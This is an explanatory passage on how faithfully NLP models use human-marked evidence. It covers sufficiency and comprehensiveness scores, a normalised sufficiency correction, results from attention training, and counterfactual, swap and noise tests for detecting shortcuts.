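Sometimes the annotation is incomplete. In a claim about the release date of the album *No Way Out*, the annotator did not mark the title. A model such as RoBERTa cannot identify the album from the marked words alone, and confidence fell by 0.995 in this example. In a comment with two personal attacks, the annotator marked one. Deleting it lowered confidence by only 0.001 because the other attack remained.

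In other cases the annotation is reasonable, but the model has not learned to predict from it alone. One inference example pairs a sentence about a man who "sits" on a couch with one about a man who is "laying" down. People marked these two words, which are enough to show the contradiction. Deleting them lowered the model's confidence by 0.999, but keeping only them lowered it by 0.998. The annotation therefore got nearly the best possible comprehensiveness score and nearly the worst possible sufficiency score.

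The results also depended on the model. On five of the six datasets, human annotations had worse sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or random forests, which are much simpler models. This may be because RoBERTa uses word order and context, which deletion destroys, while a model that only counts words is less affected. RoBERTa was the most accurate of the four models, so a worse sufficiency score doesn't necessarily mean a worse model.

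A model's default prediction can also distort the scores. In a dataset of Wikipedia comments, people marked personal attacks and usually left harmless comments unmarked. The model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so its confidence hardly changed when a harmless comment was cut down to its marked words, even though there were often none. This made the empty annotation look sufficient.

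Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing the marked words with an empty text:

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (fall with only the marked words / fall with an empty text)

A higher normalised sufficiency is better. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.90 with the full text and 0.85 with only the marked words, a fall of 0.05. If its confidence with an empty text is 0.50, a fall of 0.40, normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.05/0.40 = 0.875. If its confidence with an empty text is 0.84, normalised sufficiency is only 1 − 0.05/0.06, or about 0.17, because the model is almost as confident with no words as with the marked ones. After this correction, the annotations of harmless comments were barely better than an empty text.

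These failures make removal scores for aligned models harder to interpret. If an attention map matches the human highlights but scores poorly on comprehensiveness, the model may be using other words, or the annotators may have left out repeated evidence. Comparing an aligned and an ordinary model on the same deletions avoids this problem, but it needs a control. Deleting an equal number of unmarked words would show whether one model is more sensitive to missing text in general.

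### Sufficiency as a measure of context

In November 2025, Kamp and colleagues compared the sufficiency of human annotations with the gains from training attention on them and with how well a model could learn to predict which words people had marked. They expected annotations with good sufficiency to be more useful for training and easier to predict.

The study found no correlation between sufficiency and how well models learned to predict the marks. For BERT, better sufficiency went with larger gains from attention training, but the correlation (−0.49) was not significant. Each correlation used only six datasets, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

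The results for individual texts were clearer for some models, but in the opposite direction. Models were often more accurate on texts where confidence fell most when only the marked words remained. Part of this pattern is probably arithmetic, because the score is based on the probability of the correct label. If the model gives that label a probability of 0.20 on the full text, the fall cannot exceed 0.20, so large falls are possible only where the model already gives the correct label a high probability.

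Kamp and colleagues propose calling the score "contextual impact", because it measures how much the unmarked words change the prediction. A score near zero means the context makes little difference overall. A negative score means the context lowers the model's confidence in the correct label, as "drags" might in the film review. The average score was positive for BERT and mostly negative for ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, so the same annotations can seem insufficient for one model and more than sufficient for another.

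The gains from attention training were just as inconsistent. Kamp and colleagues divided the six datasets into 14 tasks, trained each model three times per task, and counted a gain as consistent if its estimated range excluded zero.

| Model | Tasks with a higher average score | Share of these that were consistent |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 83% |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 43% |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 25% |
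| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0% |

BERT's clearest gain was in recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

### Changing the evidence instead of deleting it

Researchers can avoid leaving gaps in the text by replacing or altering content instead of deleting it. Three such tests lead to different predictions about how a model that relies on the marked evidence will behave.

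| Change to the input | Expected result if the model relies on the marked evidence |
|---|---|
| Edit the text so that the correct label changes | The prediction changes too |
| Swap the unmarked content with that of another example | The prediction stays the same |
| Add equal noise to marked and then to unmarked words | Noise on the marked words has the larger effect |

In 2019, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to make small edits to film reviews and inference pairs that changed the correct label, and called the result counterfactually augmented data. In the film review, changing "superb" to "dreadful" makes the verdict negative but keeps the sentence natural. A model that still predicts "positive" gives too little weight to the changed word. Joshi and colleagues' consistency score uses edits of this kind.

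A correct answer on both versions is less informative, because it shows that the edited word can change the prediction but not that the model ignores everything else. A model might follow "dreadful" here and still follow a shortcut in reviews that contain one. Editors can also change a shortcut by accident. If their negative versions tend to be shorter, a model that relies on length may pass. People also have to write and check the edits, which makes large tests expensive.

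A more direct test for such shortcuts is to swap the unmarked content. Suppose a classifier identifies a cancerous skin lesion in a photograph with 90% confidence. Its confidence falls to 85% when the lesion is pasted onto the background of another cancer photograph, and to 50% when the background comes from a harmless case. Both composites have similar visible seams, so the 35-point difference is unlikely to come from the editing. It suggests that the classifier uses something in the background related to the diagnosis.

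This test cannot detect a shortcut inside the marked region, such as the lesion's scale, because the swap leaves it in place. It can also give a false alarm if the annotation is incomplete and the background contains real evidence. In text, the marked words rarely fit grammatically into another sentence, so researchers may have to replace individual names or phrases instead. For example, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in a film review can reveal a bias, but only if someone thinks to test that word.

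Noise can be added to any marked region without a human editor. Heo and colleagues used it on photographs to compare a network's dependence on relevant and irrelevant areas. For text, researchers would add the noise to each word's numerical vector. Comparing marked with unmarked words partly controls for a model that is sensitive to any disturbance, provided both sets receive the same total noise. In the ten-word review, equal noise per word would add more total noise to the six unmarked words than to the four marked ones.

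The amount of noise also determines what the test can find. With very little noise, the test measures much the same thing as a gradient, so it misses a shortcut whose effect appears only when the shortcut is changed completely. Very large noise produces vectors that match no real word, so the model's response may again reflect an unfamiliar input.
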